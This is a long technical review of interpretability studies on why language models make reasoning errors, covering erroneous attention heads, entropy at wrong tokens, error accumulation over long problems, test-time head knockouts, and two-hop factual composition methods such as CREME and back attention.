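A large positive value means that the model relied on the head to predict t. The researchers averaged this value over the ten correct predictions to find correct processing heads, and over the ten wrong predictions to find erroneous ones. On coin flips in Qwen2.5-7B, ten heads stood out in both cases, eight in the first layer and two in the fourth. Removing any of these heads reduced the probability of the original prediction to nearly zero, whether it was right or wrong, and Li and colleagues class them as basic.

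With the basic heads excluded, the two lists had almost no heads in common. This is the main evidence that separate parts of the model support the correct and the wrong token. Each list contained about 2% of the heads, or at most 16. Two random sets of 16 out of 784 would share only a third of a head on average, so two unrelated or noisy lists would also barely overlap. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues report similar results with five, ten and more samples.

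However, measuring the effect in probability could make the lists look more different than they are. Removing a head that adds 2 logits to the leader's margin lowers a probability of 98% to about 87%, but one of 99.99% only to 99.93%. Qwen2.5-7B gives its top choice a probability close to 100% when it gets a name right, and a somewhat lower one when it gets a name wrong. The same head could therefore appear to have a large effect on the errors and almost none on the correct predictions, a problem that measuring in logits would avoid.

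Calling a head an "erroneous processing head" means only that removing it lowers the probability of the wrong token in these cases. The head need not carry any information about Alexander. For Qwen2.5-7B, Li and colleagues list eight such heads that recur across tasks and error types, and five of them are in the first layer. A first-layer head receives only the tokens of the text and their positions, before the model has worked out anything about the coin or whose turn it is, so it's hard to regard it as part of a wrong line of reasoning. It probably supplies general information about the text that later components use badly in some contexts. The corresponding list for Phi-3 has no first-layer heads, so the models may differ here.

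A head's role also changes with the task. One head in the fourth layer of Qwen2.5-7B is basic for coin flips, meaning the model can't make its usual prediction without it. Li and colleagues treat the same head as erroneous in multiplication, and knock it out to correct cases where the model picked the wrong digit. Another head on their list of eight, in the first layer, is also basic for coin flips. So at least some heads favour wrong tokens only in certain contexts, though a few do so often enough to make a short list useful.

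Switching off one of these heads often restores the correct token, which is much stronger evidence of causation than their location. But the researchers tested only attention heads, not the perceptrons. In Qwen2.5-72B's sign errors on a set of 147 determinants, the wrong sign led by an average of 5.19 logits. Agarwal and colleagues switched off every attention head in an important late layer at once and corrected none of these errors. The perceptrons may matter less for copying a name than for choosing a sign, but the coin-flip experiments don't measure how much the perceptrons contribute.

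### How close the two candidates were

Li and colleagues began looking for competing trajectories because the models were less certain at wrong tokens than at correct ones. They measured the entropy of 100 predictions of each kind for every model and task. These are the averages in nats for wrong predictions, with those for correct predictions in brackets:

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
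|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.097 (0.000) | 0.512 (0.017) | 0.258 (0.009) | 0.382 (0.021) |
| Multiplication | 0.200 (0.000) | 0.429 (0.107) | 0.195 (0.015) | 0.059 (0.000) |
| Last letters | 0.230 (0.035) | 0.694 (0.152) | 0.139 (0.002) | 0.000 (0.000) |
| Folder depth | 0.241 (0.000) | 0.392 (0.032) | 0.201 (0.000) | 0.079 (0.008) |
| Adding and subtracting | 0.178 (0.000) | 0.348 (0.005) | 0.252 (0.000) | 0.166 (0.009) |
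| Counting objects | 0.192 (0.000) | 0.385 (0.016) | 0.266 (0.009) | 0.017 (0.000) |
| Homework times | 0.073 (0.006) | 0.412 (0.046) | 0.214 (0.003) | 0.340 (0.002) |

The models were less certain when wrong in 27 of the 28 comparisons, and the remaining one is level at 0.000. This makes entropy a useful warning sign, but a model that is less certain than usual can still be far from undecided. Qwen2.5-7B's average entropy for wrong names in coin flips is 0.097, compared with 0.693 for a two-way tie. A split of about 98% to 2%, or a lead of almost 4 logits, would give an entropy of 0.097.

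The average entropy would also be 0.097 if 14 of the 100 errors were exact ties and the model put all the probability on one token in the other 86. But no more than 19% of the errors can have an entropy of 0.5 or above, because otherwise the average would be higher. Whenever entropy is below 0.5, one token holds more than 80% of the probability. So when the model gave a wrong name, it strongly favoured a single token at least four times out of five, and given the sampling settings that token was almost certainly the wrong one.

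Li and colleagues interpret the table as showing that the models are "not decisively committed" to their errors. This is plausible for Phi-3, whose average entropy on coin flips corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21% between two tokens, and whose average on last letters is slightly above that of a two-way tie. The interpretation fits much less well for Qwen2.5-7B on coin flips, the case whose circuit they describe in most detail. The correct name could still be the second most likely token there, but entropy doesn't show which token is second.

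Qwen3-8B has the widest spread in entropy, from 0.382 on coin flips to 0.000 on last letters. With two candidates, an entropy that rounds to 0.000 requires a lead of about 10 logits. These confident errors are common, since the model fails on 47% of problems with ten words. Its errors can therefore be uncertain on one task and confident on another, so near-ties can't explain its failures in general.

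### Whether more steps intensify the competition

The older explanation for failures on long problems is that small errors accumulate. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a sequence. They drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results and sorted the mistakes into three kinds. In a local error, the model calculates wrongly from correct inputs. In a propagation error, it calculates correctly from wrong inputs. In a restoration error, it reaches the correct value by a wrong calculation.

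Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, so the models often carried out a step correctly on a value that was already wrong. Similarly, a model solving a coin-flip problem can write a wrong name and then reason correctly from it. Even correct final answers often followed incorrect steps. When fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-4 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the steps before them.

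Dziri and colleagues also gave a proof for procedures that apply the same operation repeatedly. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and c the greatest chance of returning from a wrong value to the right one. The probability s of having the right value after n steps then satisfies

s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s(n−1) + c

The upper bound on the probability of success falls exponentially towards c/(c + ε), where ε is the chance of making an error at a step and c is the chance that a wrong value becomes right by accident. In multiplication, a wrong number rarely becomes right by accident, so c is tiny and the probability of success falls almost to zero. A coin has only two sides, so a second mistaken flip corrects the first, which makes c equal to ε and the limit 50%.

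If a single error ruins the solution, Qwen2.5-7B's 46.2% accuracy on fifty flips requires each step to succeed with probability 0.462^(1/50), or 98.5%. A constant error rate of 1.5% per step is enough to produce the observed failures.

This assumes that accuracy means a fully correct solution, which Li and colleagues don't specify. If they counted only the final side, guessing would score 50%, and we could infer very little about the error rate from 46.2%. But Phi-3 scored 25.8% on the same task with a different decoding method, far below chance, which suggests that the measure is stricter.

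Li and colleagues stress that the main error types become more common as problems get longer. A constant error rate can also reproduce this finding, because a longer problem gives the model more chances to copy a name wrongly. At an error rate of 1.5% per step, with wrong names making up 78.6% of first errors, a wrong name would be the first error in 11% of solutions with ten flips and 42% of those with fifty. Other errors would rise from 3% to about 12%. Li and colleagues report that these changed only mildly, but some of them, such as starting from the wrong side, can happen only once per problem, whatever its length.

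Llama-3-8B's error of copying the wrong side into the conclusion is more revealing for the same reason. The model can make this error only once per problem, whether the problem has ten flips or fifty. If the error became more common in longer problems, the number of opportunities couldn't explain the increase.

To separate accumulation from a real increase in difficulty, one needs the error rate at each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general formula for the probability of getting through N steps without failure:

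S(N) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

Each λ is a hazard, the chance that a solution still correct when it reaches a step makes its first error there. Researchers can estimate the hazard for line 30 by dividing the number of first errors on that line by the number of solutions still correct when they reached it. If errors simply accumulated at a constant rate, the hazard would be about 1.5% on every line, whether the problem had ten flips or fifty. A hazard that grew from line to line would suggest an effect of the text already written, whereas a hazard that was higher in longer problems from the first line would suggest an effect of the longer prompt.

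Li and colleagues identified the first error in each solution, so they had the data to calculate the error rate by position. They report accuracy by the number of steps and errors by type, but not this rate.

Their results do allow a rougher test. They ran some tasks at one length when sorting errors and at another when trying to correct them. If the error rate per step is constant, accuracy at one length predicts accuracy at the other:

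| Task | Model | Accuracy, shorter | Predicted, longer | Actual, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 6 and 10 words | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| | Phi-3 | 53.1% | 34.8% | 20.7% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 81.0% | 70.4% | 59.0% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Counting objects, 30 and 40 entries | Llama-3-8B | 80.4% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Homework times, 10 and 20 students | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 16.9% | 1.5% |
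| | Phi-3 | 72.0% | 51.8% | 1.0% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Where the two sets of experiments used the same length, their results differ by at most 5 percentage points. A constant error rate per step fits both Qwen models on last letters, and Qwen3-8B on counting. It fits very poorly for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3 on homework times, where Qwen2.5-7B's average error rate per step would have to rise from 8.5% with ten students to 19% with twenty, and Phi-3's from 3% to 21%. So in some of these tasks, length makes individual steps less reliable, in addition to giving the model more chances to fail. A constant rate remains possible for coin flips, because the two sets of experiments don't cover that task at different lengths.

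Even where the error rate rises, competition between heads is only one possible reason. Li and colleagues suggest that a longer problem makes the correct trajectory harder to retrieve, so heads that capture only local patterns dominate more often. But the longer text could also cause errors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lists accumulated errors and long context as separate causes of failure and notes that they typically grow together. In the coin-flip layout, each line of the solution is longer than the matching sentence in the prompt, so the model has to look further back for each successive name.

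Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy step by step in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each update relative to the model's own previous total, so that one early mistake wouldn't make every later turn count as wrong. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of the tasks.

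Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen proportion of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attribute to the longer context. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that deliberate before answering did not show this effect. Self-conditioning can't explain the errors that Li and colleagues analysed, because those were first mistakes, with no earlier errors in the text, but a longer context could.

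The effect of length also depends on what the step requires. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to continue a count, add two numbers and recognise codes that had appeared before. It never lost count in 8,000 steps. Errors in handling the current record stayed between 0.4% and 0.5% per step, though the data can't exclude a moderate rise. The hazard of errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

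In most of the later recognition failures, the model either missed codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier or reported new codes as repeats. It didn't miss more codes at distances of 5 or 40 steps. Serval can't separate the effects of time, context length and the number of stored codes, but the result fits the seven tasks, where the main errors are usually failures to find an item in a long list.

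False reports of repeated codes could come from competition among the many codes in the context, and wrong names from competition among the many people in the list. Testing whether more steps intensify this competition would require comparing the same line in short and long problems. If they do, the correct name's lead over the other names should shrink as the list grows, even on lines the model gets right, and knocking out an erroneous processing head should change that lead more in longer problems. Li and colleagues report entropies and head effects by task and error type, but not by problem length.

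## Switching off heads to correct the error

If particular heads cause a model to write the wrong name, switching one of them off should restore the right one. Li and colleagues tested this on the ten wrong names they had used to find erroneous processing heads in Qwen2.5-7B. They switched off every head, one at a time, and measured the probability of the correct name. Switching off any one of four heads raised that probability by about 0.6 on average. Three of these heads are in the first layer and one is in the fourteenth.

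Removing these heads was bound to make the wrong name less likely, because the researchers had selected them for that effect. The lost probability could have gone to any other name in the problem, but most of it went to the correct one. This is better evidence of coexistence than the logit-lens ranks because it distinguishes the correct name from the other names in the problem, whereas the ranks distinguish it only from unrelated words.

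If switching off the heads only evened out the scores of the two candidates, the correct name's probability would rise to 50% at most. Its average probability rose by 0.6, so it must have passed 50% in at least two of the ten cases.

Li and colleagues then drew 100 new errors and 300 correct predictions for both coin flips and multiplication. Knocking out a single head, chosen according to the type of error, corrected many of the errors and left the correct predictions largely intact. Differences in the top choice's lead over the runner-up could produce this pattern even if the head also supports correct answers. Judging by its average entropies, Qwen2.5-7B's top choice leads by about 10 logits when the model gets a name right and by less than 4 when it gets one wrong. A disturbance that cut every lead by 6 logits would reverse the typical error and leave the typical correct prediction in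 place.

The shifts seem to be about that large, or larger. After a successful correction on coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B's average entropy is 0.022, which with two candidates means the correct name leads by almost 6 logits. It was nearly 4 logits behind before the correction, so the shift is 9 or 10 logits. This estimate is rough because it treats average entropies as if they came from a typical case. Still, it suggests that these repairs overcome large gaps, not just near-ties. That strengthens the evidence for causation, but this experiment doesn't support the claim that the candidates are close.

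Li and colleagues also looked at which heads supported the corrected predictions. Of the top 15, 14 were also in the top 15 for predictions that had been right from the start. They conclude that the correct mechanism was there all along and that the erroneous heads had suppressed it. The overlap is less impressive if the 15 include the ten basic heads, which the model needs to produce any name, right or wrong. The researchers don't say whether the ten are included. If they are, only five heads could have differed, and four of them matched. That would still be far more than chance, but any intervention that led the model to the right name might use the same heads.

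### Correcting errors during generation

These knockouts were applied after the fact, by researchers who already knew where the error was and what the model should have written. Li and colleagues turned them into a method that works while the model is writing, called Test-time Correction of Reasoning. It needs some preparation for each model:

1. Choose a short list of candidate heads. The researchers looked for erroneous processing heads in five of the seven tasks and picked heads that recurred across many error types and together covered all the main ones. This gave 8 heads for Qwen2.5-7B, 9 each for Phi-3 and Qwen3-8B, and 10 for Llama-3-8B.
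2. Collect errors from around 20,000 problems per task. For each error, knock out every candidate head in turn and record which knockouts restore the correct token.
3. Train a selector on these records. It is a separate language model with half a billion parameters, which reads the text so far and predicts which knockouts would work.

The model then generates text as usual while the software checks the entropy at each token. If the entropy is above 0.3, the selector ranks the candidate heads, and the model predicts the token three times, each time with a different one of the top three heads switched off. A majority vote decides which token to write.

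In the held-out test on Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one of the eight heads at random corrected 42.3% of the errors. On average, then, more than three of the eight heads could each correct a given error when switched off alone, so the wrong token seems to depend on several heads at once. The trained selector chose an effective head 79.6% of the time. On the two tasks it had not trained on, it did so 53.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for random choice.

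Before training and testing on the five tasks, the researchers removed the errors that none of the candidate heads could correct. They describe these as a small part of the data but don't give the proportion. The 42.3% and 79.6% figures therefore apply only to errors already known to be correctable.

### How much the method helps

To separate the quality of the corrections from the quality of the entropy trigger, the researchers also ran a version in which an oracle marks the exact location of each error. These are the average accuracies over the seven tasks:

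| Model | Unmodified | With entropy trigger | With oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

Qwen3-8B rose only from 80.5% to 82.1%, but it was already above 90% on four of the tasks. On multiplication by an eight-digit number, where it had the most room to improve, it went from 24.7% to 29.3%, and the oracle version gained 22.4 points.

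Each task had 100 test problems, and the results are averages over three runs, so a difference of a few points on one task could easily be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance, because accuracy rose with the entropy trigger in 26 of 28 combinations of model and task across the four main models.

Accuracy on a long problem understates the effect on individual errors. If one error ruins a solution and errors are rare at each step, the share of errors that the method removes is roughly

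1 − ln(new accuracy) / ln(old accuracy)

For Qwen2.5-7B this gives:

| Task | Unmodified | With trigger | With oracle | Errors removed, trigger | Errors removed, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 48.3% | 60.4% | 81.2% | 31% | 71% |
| Multiplication | 43.0% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 14% | 36% |
| Last letters | 11.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 15% | 32% |
| Folder depth | 56.8% | 66.6% | 71.3% | 28% | 40% |
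| Adding and subtracting | 39.2% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 17% | 49% |
| Counting objects | 52.0% | 56.0% | 76.0% | 11% | 58% |
| Homework times | 41.1% | 46.0% | 54.5% | 13% | 32% |

The method works best on coin flips, the task the researchers analysed most closely. On four of the other six tasks, more than half of the errors remain even when the oracle identifies them, and on adding and subtracting about half do. Some of these errors probably fall outside the main error types for which the researchers chose the heads. For others, the selector may have picked the wrong heads, or the model may have had no correct candidate to recover. Llama-3-8B scored 0% on multiplication with or without the oracle.

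The trigger probably explains part of the gap between the two versions, though this is an inference from the entropies that Li and colleagues did not test. The threshold of 0.3 is above the average entropy of wrong predictions in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task, including all seven for Qwen2.5-7B. That model's wrong predictions on coin flips have an average entropy of 0.097, so at most 32% of them can exceed the threshold and set off the trigger.

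Phi-3 fits this explanation. Its average is above 0.3 on every task, and the oracle adds only 4.6 points, compared with 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3-8B fits less well, because its averages are all below the threshold but the oracle adds only 5.4 points. The trigger can also go off when the model is uncertain but right, and a knockout may then introduce an error.

The gains are smaller outside the seven tasks. On Big-GSM, a set of school math word problems that need more steps than usual, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 52.7% to 54.4% and Phi-3's from 52.5% to 53.9%, without retraining the selector.

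The researchers also tried a simpler version on DeepSeek-R1-distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that can check its work and backtrack. For each of three tasks, they used ten errors to find the most harmful head, then switched it off whenever the entropy exceeded 0.4. Average accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the solutions became 13.6% shorter. For coin flips, the head was one of the first-layer heads that had worked in Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of this model. This overlap makes it less likely that the head stood out in the original search only because of the ten errors used.

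### Alternatives that the researchers compared

The selector learned from tens of thousands of problems, so the improvement could come mostly from what it learned about the tasks rather than from switching off heads. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the correct tokens at the same error positions. This raised its average only to 43.9%, compared with 48.5% for the knockouts. LoFiT, which fine-tunes the outputs of selected heads, reached at most 55.8% on coin flips, while the knockouts reached 60.4%. So the same kind of training data helps less without the knockouts.

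The trained selector did better than a random choice among the candidate heads on all three tasks tested, with either detector. Which head to remove therefore depends on the context. But both selectors draw from the same short list, so the comparison can't show that the heads on the list differ from other heads.

DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the last layer's scores with those from earlier layers, left Qwen2.5-7B's average almost unchanged at 42.6% and lowered Phi-3's from 32.2% to 24.5%. This comparison is less useful because the researchers ran DoLa with a repetition penalty of 1.2, well above Qwen2.5-7B's usual 1.05, and that alone could greatly hurt performance on copying tasks.

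For the competition hypothesis, the most interesting alternative to switching off heads is to delete the token the model chose and sample again from the rest. If the correct candidate is usually the runner-up, this should work about as well as switching them off. But it helped only slightly on coin flips and made results substantially worse on multiplication and folder depth.

The researchers don't state which detector they used in this test, and whether the result counts against a correct runner-up depends on that. With an entropy trigger, the method would sometimes delete a token that was correct but uncertain, which guarantees an error. A knockout at the same token does less harm, because the model can still choose the correct token. With an oracle, the deleted token would always be wrong already, so accuracy could hardly fall. The large losses therefore suggest that the test used the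 entropy trigger. If so, they are mostly due to false alarms and are weak evidence about the runner-up. Repeating the test with the oracle would be an easy way to find out how often the correct token is second.

Intervening at uncertain tokens also seems to improve accuracy without altering any heads. *Less is More* (2026) intervenes only where entropy is high, using classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's scores with its normal prompt and its scores under a contrasting condition. This raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's average across six benchmarks by 9.28%. Improving accuracy by intervening at uncertain tokens therefore does not by itself show that particular heads caused the errors there.

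### What a successful knockout proves

If switching off a head changes the model's output from "Alexander" to "Matthew", the model needed that head's output to write "Alexander" in that context and had enough information to write "Matthew" without it. Both conclusions matter for the competition hypothesis, but the result doesn't show that the head suppressed anything to do with Matthew.

The knockout may instead act as a broad disturbance. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's candidate heads are in the first layer, so switching one off alters the input to every later layer. If the model predicts a wrong name for some incidental reason, such as an unusual combination of words, many changes to its early layers might remove that reason and change the prediction. The correct name would be a natural replacement, because the model writes the correct name on most lines anyway.

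Two of the results make it unlikely that just any disturbance would correct the error. Removing one of the basic heads, most of which are also in the first layer, made the correct name less likely at these errors. Phi-3's average accuracy rose by 4.9 points even though none of its nine candidate heads is in the first layer.

A weaker version of the alternative is harder to exclude. Suppose eight unrelated disturbances each had an independent 20% chance of correcting a given error. At least one would succeed in 83% of cases, and a selector could learn from the text which one to use. The method would then work reasonably well even if no head were devoted to wrong answers.

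*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where a similar inference failed. Wang and Veitch tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. With a simple edit, the chosen heads did much better than random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there. But when they trained the edits to be as effective as possible, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

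A trained edit can add new information to the model, whereas a knockout only removes a head's output, so the editing result doesn't carry over directly to knockouts. In *Test-time Correction of Reasoning*, the outside information comes from the selector, which has learned which knockouts produce the right answer in which contexts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the more general point that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the change or the best place to make it. In Qwen2.5-7B, knocking out any one of several heads can correct the same error, so no particular head has to be removed.

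Comparing the candidate heads with random heads from the whole model would decide between these explanations. An experimenter could draw random sets of eight heads, matched to the candidates by layer and by how much removing them changes the model's predictions in general, then train a selector for each set and test it on the same new errors. The original search over all 784 heads can't replace this test, because it used only ten errors and many of the heads may have little effect on any prediction.

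If switching off the matched heads corrected about as many errors, disturbance and a good selector would be enough to explain the improvement. Under the competition account, switching them off should correct far fewer errors and often replace one wrong name with another.

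## Questions that join two known facts

To complete the sentence "The head of state of the country where ORLAN holds citizenship is", a model needs two facts: that the artist ORLAN is a citizen of France, and that Emmanuel Macron is France's head of state. This is a two-hop question, where each hop is one step of the inference. A model that can write out its steps can write "France" first and then name its head of state. Most of the experiments here require an immediate answer, so the model must either find "France" internally or reach the answer without it.

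Models often fail such questions even when they know both facts. Researchers call this the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measure it as a share of the questions for which a model gets each hop right on its own:

gap = (both hops right, combination wrong) / (both hops right)

Across four kinds of question, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but it didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which never state the question. They give ten solved examples, such as song titles paired with the singer's year of birth, and the model has to infer what connects them. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter model came much closer to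 closing it.

Three candidates can compete for the answer:

- The final answer, "Macron".
- The intermediate answer, "France".
- A shortcut answer, which links the subject directly to the last relation. The home country of the sport associated with the footballer Giorgio Chinaglia is England, but LLaMA-2-7B answers Italy, which is Chinaglia's own country.

In the coin-flip problems, "Alexander" did not help the model reach the correct answer, "Matthew". Here the model may need "France" to reach "Macron", so "France" can both support the right answer and compete with it.

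### Errors sorted by the answer they produce

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted the errors that LLaMA-2-7B made on a set of 200 two-hop examples:

| Error | Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Nationality of the performer of "I Feel Love" | United States | United Kingdom or Italy | 15% |
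| Incomplete reasoning | Head of state of ORLAN's country | Emmanuel Macron | France | 36% |
| Hasty answer, near the right one | Capital of the country where "Work from Home" originated | Washington, D.C. | Los Angeles or New York | 14% |
| Hasty answer, by shortcut | Home country of Chinaglia's sport | England | Italy | 12% |

They applied the logit lens to one example of each type and compared each with a question that names the intermediate answer, such as "The head of state of France is". In the distortion example, the singer's name, Donna Summer, never stood out from other tokens. "France" appeared in the middle layers, but more weakly than when the question named it. In the capital-city example, "United States of America" appeared only at the last layer, too late for the model to look up a capital.

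From this they conclude that all these errors come from an intermediate answer that is missing, weak or late. The evidence for the distortion errors is thin, because it rests on a single example and on readings at only the last token of the question. The model could have represented Donna Summer at another token, for instance in the song's title.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the models use the intermediate answer when they have it. Li, Jiang and colleagues recalculated the internal vector at one layer at a time so that the intermediate answer had the lowest logit in the vocabulary and all other logits stayed the same. In layers 15 to 20, this made the correct final answer less likely, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. The researchers set negative effects to zero and rescaled the rest, so the results show at which layers the intermediate answer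 matters but not how much.

To repair errors, they ran the model on a failed question and on the matching question that names the intermediate answer, then copied individual outputs from the second run into the first. Copying attention outputs at the last token in layers 18 and 19 helped most. Their editing method, CREME, changes the weights of attention layers in that region so that the failed question produces the output of the matching one, while outputs for other inputs stay nearly unchanged. The method requires the intermediate answer but not the final one.

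One such edit can also change the answers to related questions. LLaMA-2-7B had given France as the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. After the edit, the model answered reworded versions of the question correctly, and its answer for the city where Dupin's creator died changed from Paris to Baltimore. Average gains were modest, with accuracy rising from 6.3% to 18.3% on reworded questions and from 29.9% to 38.3% on new questions that share the first hop.

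Li, Jiang and colleagues also counted how often the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one that the model had originally given. CREME raised this share from 59.5% to 87.5% in LLaMA-2-7B. The starting figure is surprisingly high for questions the model had failed, probably because the researchers found the failures by sampling answers to questions but measured the scores on sentences for the model to complete. On reworded versions of the same items, the correct answer scored higher in only 35.7% of cases.

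So the order of the two candidates often depends on the wording, as one would expect if their scores were close. But the correct answer had an average probability of only 3.2% before the edit, so in many cases both candidates may have trailed some other token. (That figure understates longer answers, because it averages over all the tokens in the answer.)

The same comparison shows why an intervention may raise the correct answer's probability without correcting the output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed a repair that moves internal vectors between passes. It more than doubled the correct answer's probability on average, but it also raised the wrong answer's probability. With the repair, the correct answer was more probable than the wrong one in 53.0% of cases, fewer than with no intervention.

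### How the intermediate answer wins

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) explain why a model might stop at the first hop. They used prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold, the intermediate answer is Maria, and the shortcut answer is Constanze, Mozart's own spouse.

Their method, logit flow, traces where in the text, and at what depth, the support for a prediction arises. It splits attention heads into neurons, as Rai and colleagues did with perceptrons, and has three steps:

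1. Score every neuron by how much its output v raises the log-probability of the predicted token s when added to the layer's input h. Both probabilities come from the logit lens: score = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h).
2. Take the 300 attention neurons with the highest scores and calculate how strongly each earlier perceptron neuron activates them. This gives credit to early neurons that don't promote the answer themselves but switch on later ones that do.
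3. Add up the scores for each layer and each position in the text.

Yu and colleagues first applied this to single-hop prompts. In "Mozart's mother is", the model processes "Mozart" before it reaches "mother", so its vectors at "Mozart" must work equally well for his mother, Maria, and his father, Leopold. The logits at that position don't separate the two. In Llama2-7B, layers 7 to 20 mostly hold general knowledge about a person, and layers 20 to 31 combine it with the relation and pick out Maria.

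In the two-hop prompt, "mother" still comes before "spouse", and a position can draw only on earlier text. The vectors at "mother" are therefore identical in both prompts, and those in the late layers promote Maria regardless of what follows.

On 568 questions of this form in which all the answers were people, Llama2-7B favoured the correct answer in 52.3%, the intermediate answer in 42.4% and the shortcut answer in 5.3%. The intermediate answer accounted for about nine in ten errors. The shares add up to 100%, presumably because Yu and colleagues ranked only these three candidates, so the model's accuracy may be lower when it can answer with any words.

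When the model failed, logit flow showed a much stronger influence from "mother" than when it succeeded. The model needs to know who Mozart's mother was, but according to Yu and colleagues, this information reaches the last position too late in the failures. The last position draws information about Maria from "mother" at about layer 28, after the layers that hold general knowledge about Maria have run. Only layers 28 to 31 remain to get from Maria to her husband. They raise Leopold's score, but the copied information raises Maria's more.

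Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of information copied from "mother" adds 3 logits to "Maria" directly and 1 logit to "Leopold" through the last few layers. Copying one unit widens Maria's lead by 2 logits, and copying three widens it by 6. Both logits rise, so looking at either one alone would suggest progress, but the correct answer, Leopold, falls further behind as more information is copied.

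Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used activation patching and when they tested two newer Llama models. However, the failures and successes are hard to compare because logit flow traces support for whichever token the model predicts, which is Maria in the failures and Leopold in the successes. The vectors at "mother" promote Maria in both groups, so that position would probably look more important in the failures even if the model copied the same amount from it each time. Tracing both names in both groups would avoid this problem.

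### Returning late results to early layers

If the model finds Maria too late, it should help to make her available earlier. Ordinary attention at a given layer compares and copies vectors from that same layer. In back attention, a low layer looks up vectors from higher layers:

B = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

(The formula omits the output matrix, which is applied afterward.) Q comes from the low layer, K and V come from the higher layers, and d is the length of the query vectors. The model runs once as usual, adds B to the input of the low layer, and then runs again. In the Mozart example, the trained module took information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and passed it to layer 6 at the last position, in time for the middle layers to look up Maria's spouse.

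Yu and colleagues trained this module in five models and left the original weights alone. Accuracy on a set of 3,484 two-hop questions rose as follows:

| Model | Before | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

Some of these gains may come from learning the question format or the facts rather than from the route itself, because the "before" column shows the accuracy of models with no training on the task. The same module also raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 21.1% to 88.9% on a set of arithmetic word problems. The natural comparison would be to fine-tune an ordinary module of the same size on the same data.

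A small experiment with models trained from scratch gives a cleaner comparison, because every model learned from the same sums of two or three numbers. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%. In this experiment, passing a late result back to an early layer improved accuracy about as much as adding a second layer.

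Yu and colleagues' timing account differs from the one that Li, Li and colleagues give for the coin-flip problems, in which the model already has a correct mechanism but other heads suppress it. In the timing account, the correct answer is only partly formed when the model has to reply, and removing whatever supports Maria could also remove the information that leads to Leopold.

### Answers with no visible intermediate step

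Some correct answers show no sign of an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer at every layer and every query token in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They recorded the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it ranks first among all tokens in the vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

For 82% of the questions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate answer either reached the top two at some point or never made the top ten. When the model had to give the Spanish word for a word's opposite, the opposite appeared before its translation. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any readable trace of the director.

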